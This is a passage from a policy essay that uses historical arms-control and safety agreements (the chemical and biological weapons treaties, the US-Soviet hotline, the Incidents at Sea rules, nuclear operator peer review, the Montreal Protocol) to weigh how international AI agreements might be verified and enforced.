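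Politics also limited the response. In 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the joint UN-OPCW investigation that had blamed Syria. The next year, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself name those responsible, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. After the government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW said there might be more than 100 sites to examine, far more than Syria had originally declared. Still, the inspections had removed most of a large stockpile during a civil war, which bombing could hardly have done as safely.

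The schedules can also fall behind the technology. In March 2018, a nerve agent that was not on any schedule poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Members agreed in November 2019 to add this family of agents to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. Over 27 months, even the slowest rate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites would cut the compute needed for a dangerous AI model by a factor of about 12. An AI agreement would need a much faster way to change its thresholds.

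### A biological ban without inspectors

Diplomats originally discussed chemical and biological weapons together. Britain proposed a separate biological treaty in 1968 because it expected a chemical ban to take much longer. The next year, President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons, which his advisers thought had little military use for a country with nuclear weapons.

The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, and American officials doubted that inspectors could find a secret programme. Britain's 1969 draft would at least have had the UN automatically investigate complaints that someone had used biological weapons. The text the two superpowers agreed on in 1971 dropped this provision. A member could complain to the UN Security Council, but either superpower could veto an investigation there. Governments accepted the weak treaty partly because they thought they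 were banning weapons that few armies wanted.

The treaty also left room for argument about what it banned. It allows countries to keep microbes and toxins for protective and other peaceful purposes, in quantities that fit those purposes. Studying a dangerous microbe to develop a vaccine may therefore be legal, while similar work to prepare an attack is not.

The Soviet Union expanded its secret biological weapons programme soon after signing the treaty. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in it, many of them at an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the cause remained in dispute until after the Soviet Union collapsed. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris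 Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

These revelations damaged trust for decades. Some governments wanted inspectors because a promise had not been enough, but many American officials concluded that a country able to hide such a large programme could also fool inspectors. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too, a belief that neither side had a good way to correct without inspections.

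In 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia tried to repair the damage by agreeing to visit one another's biological sites, but this made things worse in some respects. Russia never opened its main military laboratories, and the visits ended within a few years. The Russians did visit facilities of the American drug company Pfizer, which made other American drug companies wary of inspections.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

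In 1995 a group of treaty members began negotiating a protocol that would have added an inspection system to the biological treaty. Under the text their chairman presented in March 2001, each country would have declared its main biodefence work, high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and some other sites. A new organisation would have made up to 120 visits a year, many of them to declared sites chosen at random, and the host country would have controlled how much the visitors saw.

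A country could also have requested an investigation of a suspicious site or disease outbreak. A site investigation would have needed a majority vote of the new organisation's executive council. That would have been harder to obtain than a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council object. An earlier draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group, which negotiated the protocol, provided for annual meetings of all members, and for special sessions if a majority supported one member's request.

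On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that his government would not support the draft protocol, even with changes. He gave several reasons, and the protocol's supporters had answers to them.

| American objection | Supporters' reply |
|---|---|
| A cheater could hide weapons work in a legitimate laboratory or at an undeclared site | Declarations and visits would make a secret programme harder to conceal, and suspicious sites could face an investigation |
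| Visits would reveal weaknesses in American biodefence | Managed access would protect the details |
| Companies could lose trade secrets | The host would decide what visitors saw |
| Other countries would use the protocol to attack export controls | Each government would still decide what to export |

The first objection was the strongest. If the host controlled what visitors saw, a visit could reveal few secrets but also prove little. Supporters hoped the protocol would make cheating harder and riskier and give governments a way to investigate their suspicions, though they did not claim it would catch every cheater.

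European governments and other American allies, including Japan and Australia, wanted to finish the protocol. China, Iran, Cuba and Pakistan also had objections, and wanted limits on the export controls of the Australia Group, countries that coordinate restrictions on materials useful for chemical and biological weapons. Russia wanted the protocol to define forbidden types and quantities, which others feared would make small amounts of a weapon seem legal. Because the talks required consensus, they could have failed even with American support.

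The main American drug industry association opposed random visits but was prepared to accept investigations of specific accusations if trade secrets were strongly protected. European companies also disliked random visits, but their governments were more willing to overrule them.

### Which explanation fits best?

Microbes are hard to inspect because they reproduce. Under ideal conditions, bacteria that double every half hour multiply a billionfold in 15 hours, so a country needs neither a large stockpile nor a large factory. Inspectors therefore can't rely on quantities as the chemical schedules do. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, biotechnology is both hard to tell from weapons work and widely used. Around 2000, the Pentagon secretly built a small plant in Nevada from commercial equipment to see whether anyone would notice. The plant made only harmless microbes, and nobody is known to have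 detected it from outside.

Inspectors can still sometimes find biological weapons work. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors learned that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals needed. They kept asking where it had gone, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons. But these inspectors had much greater powers than the protocol would have provided, and they still needed four years. Because of the technology, an ordinary inspection system would give less assurance than the chemical one. But dozens of governments thought even limited assurance worth having, so the technology does not explain why the biological treaty has no inspection system at all.

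Commercial secrecy is also an incomplete explanation, because chemical companies had trade secrets too. Drug companies had more to fear, since an inspector who left with a few cells might take the basis of a valuable product. They also had less to gain, because the protocol, unlike the chemical treaty, would not have cut off exports from countries that stayed outside it. AI developers have similar fears about trade secrets, so governments might win their support by allowing the freest trade in advanced chips only among countries that admit inspectors.

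Biodefence probably mattered more to the American government than it admitted. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed the Nevada plant and other secret projects, including a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. American officials called this work defensive and legal, but they would have had trouble explaining it to inspectors. The chemical treaty required countries to give up their weapons and reveal some information about their defences. The United States had less to hide under that treaty because it had already decided to destroy its chemical stockpile.

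Domestic politics helps explain when the United States rejected the protocol. George W. Bush's administration distrusted several arms control agreements, and in December 2001 it announced that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A different president might have asked for changes to the protocol instead of rejecting it. But American agencies had already disagreed for years under Bill Clinton about how many visits to allow.

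The difficulty of detecting biological weapons was probably the underlying cause, because it let American officials conclude that the drawbacks of inspections would outweigh the benefits. That conclusion was still a political choice. The United States had an unusually large drug industry and biodefence programme to protect, and no important industry that would benefit from the treaty. Some of its allies considered the same technology and wanted inspections.

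### The talks since 2001

Members have continued to meet, but for two decades they avoided negotiating on verification. In 2016 Iran blocked most of a plan for further work, saying the plan would make governments too comfortable without a binding agreement. At the next major conference, in 2022, an Iranian delegate gave sanctions as the reason for objecting, according to BWPP, a network of organisations that follows the talks. The conference still set up a working group, whose mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures", as quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

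The treaty's weakness showed that same year, when Russia accused the United States of running military biological programmes in Ukraine. The United States and Ukraine denied it. Russia took the complaint to the Security Council, where only China voted with it for an investigation. There was no standing body of inspectors to check the accusation or clear the accused. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, calls Russia's claims about laboratories in Ukraine disinformation.

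The United States had resisted verification since 2001, but on 23 September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the biological treaty "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the proposal "brilliant", according to Fluegel.

Little has come of it so far. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, reports that the White House published no plan and that the United States gave the working group no paper on the subject when it met that December. Instead, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested at a lunchtime event in Geneva that AI could help countries fill in their voluntary annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen DNA orders. He mentioned effective verification only at the end, as a goal, and did not connect it with AI.

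Fluegel thinks AI could help by searching public information for signs of secret programmes, but reports that no expert expects it to solve the verification problem alone. One reason is false alarms. Suppose software examines 50,000 laboratories, five of which do secret weapons work. If it flags 90 percent of those five and 1 percent of the rest, it will produce about 500 false alarms and four or five correct ones. Someone would still have to visit the flagged laboratories to find out which alarms were correct. Rivals would also have to trust American software.

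The American government may also lack the staff to develop the idea. UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons*, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that the White House had about 30 biosecurity specialists at the end of Biden's term. Trump's White House has at times had nobody working solely on biosecurity, and now relies on a small group that includes a part-time employee of a research organisation.

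The working group has moved slowly. It failed to finish its report in December 2025, and Russia blocked the agenda of the annual meeting that followed. According to CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026), when the group met again in February, the Russian delegation described the discussion as only a "first reading" of the text, and the chairman rejected that description.

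The next session, in August, made more progress, but familiar disputes came up again. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. India wanted any future system to treat all members equally. Sanctions and export controls were probably the hardest subject, because importing countries wanted to challenge refusals to sell them equipment and exporting countries wanted to keep the final decision on sales. The United States and Iran, which rarely agree, agreed to ask for more time to study one proposal.

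By the end of August, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 percent of the draft report. A deal is further off than that figure suggests, because any country can still reject the whole text. Even if every country accepts it, the draft would only set up another working group to develop ideas for verification, without creating inspectors. United Nations recordings of the talks show delegates still discussing whether that work should cover forbidden activities, quantities of microbes, and equipment.

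The last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, before a major review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding", as CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports. Some delegates have begun to discuss relying instead on the 1925 ban on using these weapons, because it could provide a basis for investigating attacks.

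The UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged chemical or biological attacks, but his procedures date from around 1990. In October, Russia, China, Iran and 15 other countries asked him to organise a review, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). A review could modernise the procedures, or give countries that fear an investigation a chance to weaken them. Either way, investigators would normally arrive only after someone had reported an attack.

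## What led rivals to share safety rules in other fields?

The biological weapons talks have stalled partly over how much foreign inspectors may see. Rivals have found it easier to agree where they had to reveal less to one another's governments. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and agreed on rules for their warships. Reactor operators in rival countries began reviewing one another's plants, and nearly every country stopped making the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

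### A hotline that people tested every hour

During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its messages home by commercial telegram. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, quotes the ambassador recalling how he prayed that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way to the telegraph office. In June 1963, the American and Soviet governments agreed on a hotline that replaced the telegrams with a direct link between teleprinters. Operators tested it every hour, often by sending passages from literature, so they would have noticed a fault long before a crisis.

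American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline between Washington and Moscow in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were heading to the area to investigate the attack, not to join the war. In 1971 the two countries also promised to warn each other about nuclear accidents and some planned missile launches.

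Ruhl proposes a similar agreement for AI, which could also include notice of major training runs and new military systems. He concedes that nobody can measure how much hotlines help, because most of the messages are secret and no one can know how a crisis would have gone without the hotline.

### Rules for warships

The hotline let leaders explain an incident at sea but did little to prevent one. American and Soviet ships shadowed each other closely, and pilots practised attacks on the other side's ships. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making another low pass near an American aircraft carrier, killing its whole crew, as Pedrozo (2012) recounts in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*.

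The United States had proposed talks that March, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Naval officers then needed only two sessions of nine days each to reach an agreement. In *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, Smith credits this speed to practical discussions held away from political attention.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed in May 1972, regulated how ships and aircraft behaved near each other but did not limit the size of either navy. Ships had to stay far enough apart to avoid a collision, and a ship following another could not get in its way. Captains could not simulate attacks, launch objects towards a passing ship or shine lights at its bridge. Pilots could not perform aerobatics over ships. Each side also had to give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of anything that might endanger ships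 or aircraft. FAS notes that a 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships.

A camera can record most of these forbidden acts. By contrast, the 2015 agreement between China and the United States not to steal trade secrets online depended on intent, because it banned only theft meant to help their companies. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, the deal soon failed, and neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A rule against AI agents entering another country's computers without permission would therefore be easier to apply than a rule against hostile use of AI.

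Moscow had several reasons to change its mind. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, think fear of escalation probably mattered most. The Soviet navy was sending young, inexperienced captains far from home, where a collision might draw in other ships before anyone in Moscow could intervene. It had also begun to spy off the American coast, so its ships were as exposed to harassment as American ones. Relations between the two governments were also improving, and a formal relationship with the US Navy gave Soviet admirals prestige at home.

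The US and Soviet navies met every year to review the previous year's incidents, even when relations collapsed. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet forces of repeatedly breaking the rules around the USS *Harlan County*. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the May meeting. Winkler (2022) reports in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that a Pentagon lawyer objected because the meeting existed to deal with violations and Moscow might treat a postponement as a breach. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the lavish social programme. Their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

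The meetings changed behaviour on both sides. US Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when his officers raised a pattern of harassment, it stopped. The Americans in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. According to the US Navy, American and Russian officers were still holding these meetings in 2018, four years after Russia seized Crimea.

Pedrozo, citing a retired American admiral, reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. The agreement may not explain the whole drop. Redden and Saunders note that incidents had also fallen in late 1968 and 1969, without any agreement, before rising again. The agreement faced a harder test during the war of October 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships were in the eastern Mediterranean. Pedrozo knows of no serious incident between them.

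The rules worked less well where the two sides disagreed about who had a right to be in an area. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered waters Moscow claimed off Crimea. The rules also leave a gap for drones. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and then struck it. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, says the fighter's actions would have broken the agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

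### Why China left calls unanswered

The United States and China signed their own maritime safety agreement in 1998. It provided for regular meetings but had no detailed rules like those of 1972. Redden and Saunders add that the Americans wanted to discuss how ships and aircraft should behave, while the Chinese wanted to discuss wider political and military questions.

Better rules might not have helped. The United States considers it legal to spy from anywhere outside a country's territorial waters, which end 12 nautical miles from the coast. China objects to military surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast. Chinese crews have harassed American ships and aircraft in this zone to make the missions riskier and persuade the Americans to stop. A government that creates danger for this purpose has little reason to accept rules that remove it. The two countries did adopt detailed rules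 for encounters in 2014, yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of its aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade.

The telephone lines between the two governments have a similar record. Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* describes most of the failures below, and Ruhl mentions the 2020 call.

| Crisis | What happened |
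|---|---|
| 1999: American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered |
| 2001: a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided | Calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered |
| 2020: Chinese officers feared an American attack | The top American general reportedly reassured his counterpart by telephone |
| 2022: the US House speaker visited Taiwan | China left the military line unused and cancelled other military talks |
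| 2023: the United States shot down a Chinese balloon | China declined the US defence secretary's call |

The Pentagon asked for the 2023 call immediately after it shot down the balloon, according to CNN (2023). China refused, and its defence ministry blamed US actions, The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* reports. In each of the four failures, China had a grievance, and answering might have looked like forgiveness. This fits Weisiger's idea that a refusal can show resolve. In 2020, by contrast, Chinese officers wanted to know whether an attack was coming.

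This is a problem for the AI incident channel, because a government would mostly use it to explain an accident to another government that was angry about it. A written notice sent automatically to the other side's engineers would be more likely to get through, because no official would have to accept a call.

Elmgren and Koh want the channel to handle only technical facts about an incident, not blame. They would place it in civilian agencies because governments tend to suspend military contacts first. Staff would use it regularly between emergencies. It would also have to be faster than the existing military line, which needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose standing meetings modelled on the 1998 maritime agreement, with shared definitions of an incident and a joint review after each one. The maritime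 meetings are a good precedent for keeping officials in contact but a poor one for changing what crews do.

As in 1972, both governments now have reason to fear that an accident will look like an attack. An admiral could order his captains to keep their distance, but private companies run most AI agents. Civilian ships caused the same difficulty in 2009, when two Chinese cargo ships helped to block an American surveillance ship, and Pedrozo points out that an agreement between navies would not have bound them. The officers who met each year under the 1972 agreement also had both the knowledge and the authority they needed. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, the people in both countries who know most about testing AI models often lack the authority to regulate them.

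### How reactor operators came to inspect one another

Private companies also run most American nuclear reactors, and one accident persuaded them to open their plants to each other. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The staff misread their instruments and reduced the flow of cooling water, and about half of the reactor core melted. The staff of a similar reactor in Ohio had dealt with the same fault 18 months earlier, but nobody had warned Three Mile Island.

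Little radiation escaped in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, but the owners of the other US reactors realised that the worst operator among them could ruin the whole industry. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The political scientist Joseph Rees wrote about them in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*.

Roughly every two years, the institute sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. The team includes staff from other companies' plants. Its members watch crews in the control room and on a simulator, follow maintenance work, read internal records and interview employees. The plant then receives a grade from 1 to 5.

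The institute does not publish its findings, because staff would admit fewer mistakes if journalists and lawyers could read about them. A campaign group sued to obtain some of the reports the institute had shared with the government's nuclear regulator, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the regulator could keep them secret. Because of this secrecy, the public cannot tell whether the reviews are strict.

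Operators have several reasons to act on a bad review. Company heads learn one another's grades at an annual meeting. The industry's insurer requires membership of the institute and considers the grades when setting premiums. If the damage from an accident at any American plant exceeded that plant's insurance, every owner would by law have to pay up to about $160 million per reactor towards the damage.

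This peer pressure is backed by a regulator that can close a plant. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the regulator shut it down after finding that operators had slept on duty. Only after that, the head of the institute wrote a damning letter to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left.

Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per American reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990. The reviews probably contributed, but regulation became stricter over the same period.

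After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, Soviet and Western nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members review one another's plants. It was established in Moscow in May 1989. Its members are mostly companies, so a review does not require one government to admit another's inspectors. However, the members have no common insurer or regulator, and reviews were at first voluntary. Reviewers also paid more attention to how staff ran a plant than to its design. The reviews had not led to repairs of the weak flood defences at Fukushima before a tsunami caused meltdowns there in 2011. The association then widened its reviews and required one at every plant at least every four years.

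Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, uses the nuclear industry as a model for AI. He proposes requiring frontier developers to insure themselves against catastrophes, which would give insurers a reason to monitor them and press for safer practices. AI developers already share some of the reactor owners' fear, because an accident like the attack on Hugging Face could lead to restrictions on all of them.

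But in 1979 most American electricity companies had a local monopoly, so they lost no customers by teaching a neighbour to run its reactor better. AI developers compete for the same customers, and their training methods are valuable trade secrets. Antitrust law also makes them cautious about cooperating. They have no common insurer, and no regulator can shut down their models as it could shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. American and Chinese developers are therefore unlikely to admit each other's staff soon. They could more easily exchange accident reports. Sharing such reports between nuclear operators might have been enough to prevent the meltdown at Three Mile Island.

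### Ending a profitable product

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-flammable chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. British scientists reported severe seasonal losses of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, and its members have tightened it several times since.

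| Year agreed | What richer countries had to do |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Halve production and use of CFCs by 1999 |
| 1990 | End them by 2000 |
| 1992 | End them by 1996, apart from a few essential uses |

Members of the Montreal Protocol could not buy CFCs from countries outside it. Later, they also could not sell CFCs to those countries or buy refrigerators containing CFCs from them. A country that stayed out would therefore lose customers and suppliers as others joined, but members could keep trading with it if it met the same limits.

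Poorer countries with low consumption got ten more years to comply. China and India still refused to join at first, because they expected to need millions of refrigerators. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay poorer countries the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, and both joined within two years. The fund has since received more than $4 billion. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on its committee, so neither group can control the money alone.

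Under the Montreal Protocol, expert panels review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. The technology panel includes engineers from industry, who know which uses of a chemical already have a substitute. Members can then vote to speed up the cuts for a chemical the agreement already covers. A decision by a qualified majority binds every member, without a new treaty to ratify. An AI agreement could use the same method to lower its compute threshold as algorithms improve.

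The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had long opposed limits on them, but in 1986 it accepted the idea of an international limit. American regulators were likely to act anyway, and a rule for the United States alone would have left foreign competitors free to sell CFCs. DuPont also knew how to develop substitutes, but they would cost more, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained legal.

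DuPont had still not fully changed its position in early March 1988, when its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts in CFCs. Later that month a scientific panel reported that ozone was already declining over heavily populated regions, and within days DuPont promised to stop making CFCs altogether. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, so it could act on the evidence without losing much income.

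World production fell from roughly a million tonnes in 1986 to almost nothing after 2010. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

The agreement survived cheating. In 2018 scientists found that annual emissions of one banned CFC had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced about half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

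Gan cites the Montreal Protocol as a precedent because its members could check compliance with its terms. Advanced AI depends on even fewer suppliers than CFCs did, so restrictions on trade in chips could put pressure on countries that stay out, as the protocol's trade restrictions did. But R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that AI has no equivalent of the tonnage that naval treaties limited. A given amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, while the damage done by a tonne of a given CFC stays the same. Unlike illegal CFCs, a hidden training run leaves no traces in the air that other countries can measure.

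AI developers also have no equivalent of the CFC substitutes that DuPont could sell. A limit on dangerous models would be much easier to accept if a safer model could do everything they can. CFCs were also a small part of DuPont's business, while frontier models are most of what OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

### Did these agreements change much?

States usually keep their agreements, but that may only be because they avoid promising anything difficult. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom compare them to school orchestras that still make few mistakes after losing most of their rehearsals, perhaps only because they have switched to easier music (*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, 1996).

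Downs and his co-authors were answering scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had found that states generally comply without the threat of punishment. The Chayeses blamed most violations on vague rules, lack of resources or social and economic change, so they preferred help and discussion to sanctions. Downs and his co-authors think these scholars' findings about compliance are largely right but that they drew the wrong lesson from them.

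One proposal is to judge an agreement by its depth, meaning how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. In one example, two countries each charge a 100 percent tariff. If they agree to cut it, each would gain even more by secretly keeping its own tariff high, and as the agreed cut gets deeper, this temptation grows faster than the benefit of the deal. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a 5 percent cut, but even a threat never to cooperate again can protect a cut of only about 37 percent. Deeper agreements therefore need stronger penalties, and states that cannot arrange them settle for shallow agreements.

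The record of arms control partly supports this. Under the 1972 agreement on missile launchers, the United States gave up no land-based missiles and the Soviet Union could finish the ones it was building. The naval treaty of 1922 was much more ambitious, and its members broke it more often. Even the United States built two aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons, although the limit was 33,000.

Downs and colleagues count the Montreal Protocol among the shallow agreements. They cite James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded that it formalized cuts polluters were already prepared to make, and they note that most of the cuts came before countries ratified it. This criticism fits the original terms for rich countries fairly well. The American government expected the health benefits of cutting CFCs to far exceed the cost, so it had reason to act whatever other countries did.

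Early cuts do not prove that the agreement had no effect, because a company that expects a limit will start to change its products before the limit becomes law. The criticism is also much weaker for the later terms, which turned a 50 percent cut into a complete ban, and for China and India, which had planned to use more CFCs. These deeper commitments came with trade restrictions and a large fund, as the theory of Downs and his co-authors would predict.

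The naval rules of 1972 were easy to follow, since a captain gives up little by keeping his distance. They still changed what crews did, and a small change may matter a lot if it prevents a war. Both governments gave up even less by keeping the hotline running, so their willingness to do so is almost no evidence of whether they would have accepted limits on their weapons.

The 2024 joint statement by the United States and China on human control of nuclear weapons is an even clearer case. Brookings points out that both governments already wanted this restraint and negotiated only when and how to announce it.

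A cap on AI training could be just as shallow. If the largest run anyone planned would take 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, every country could comply with a cap of 10²⁷ without changing anything. Negotiators could judge how deep a proposed cap is by asking which planned runs it would rule out. If it would rule out several, they would need a penalty that outweighs the gain from cheating, such as the loss of chip supplies. A country that breaks a trade agreement usually gains a little each year, so others have time to retaliate. But if a secret training run might produce a decisive advantage, the penalty has to take effect before the run is finished.
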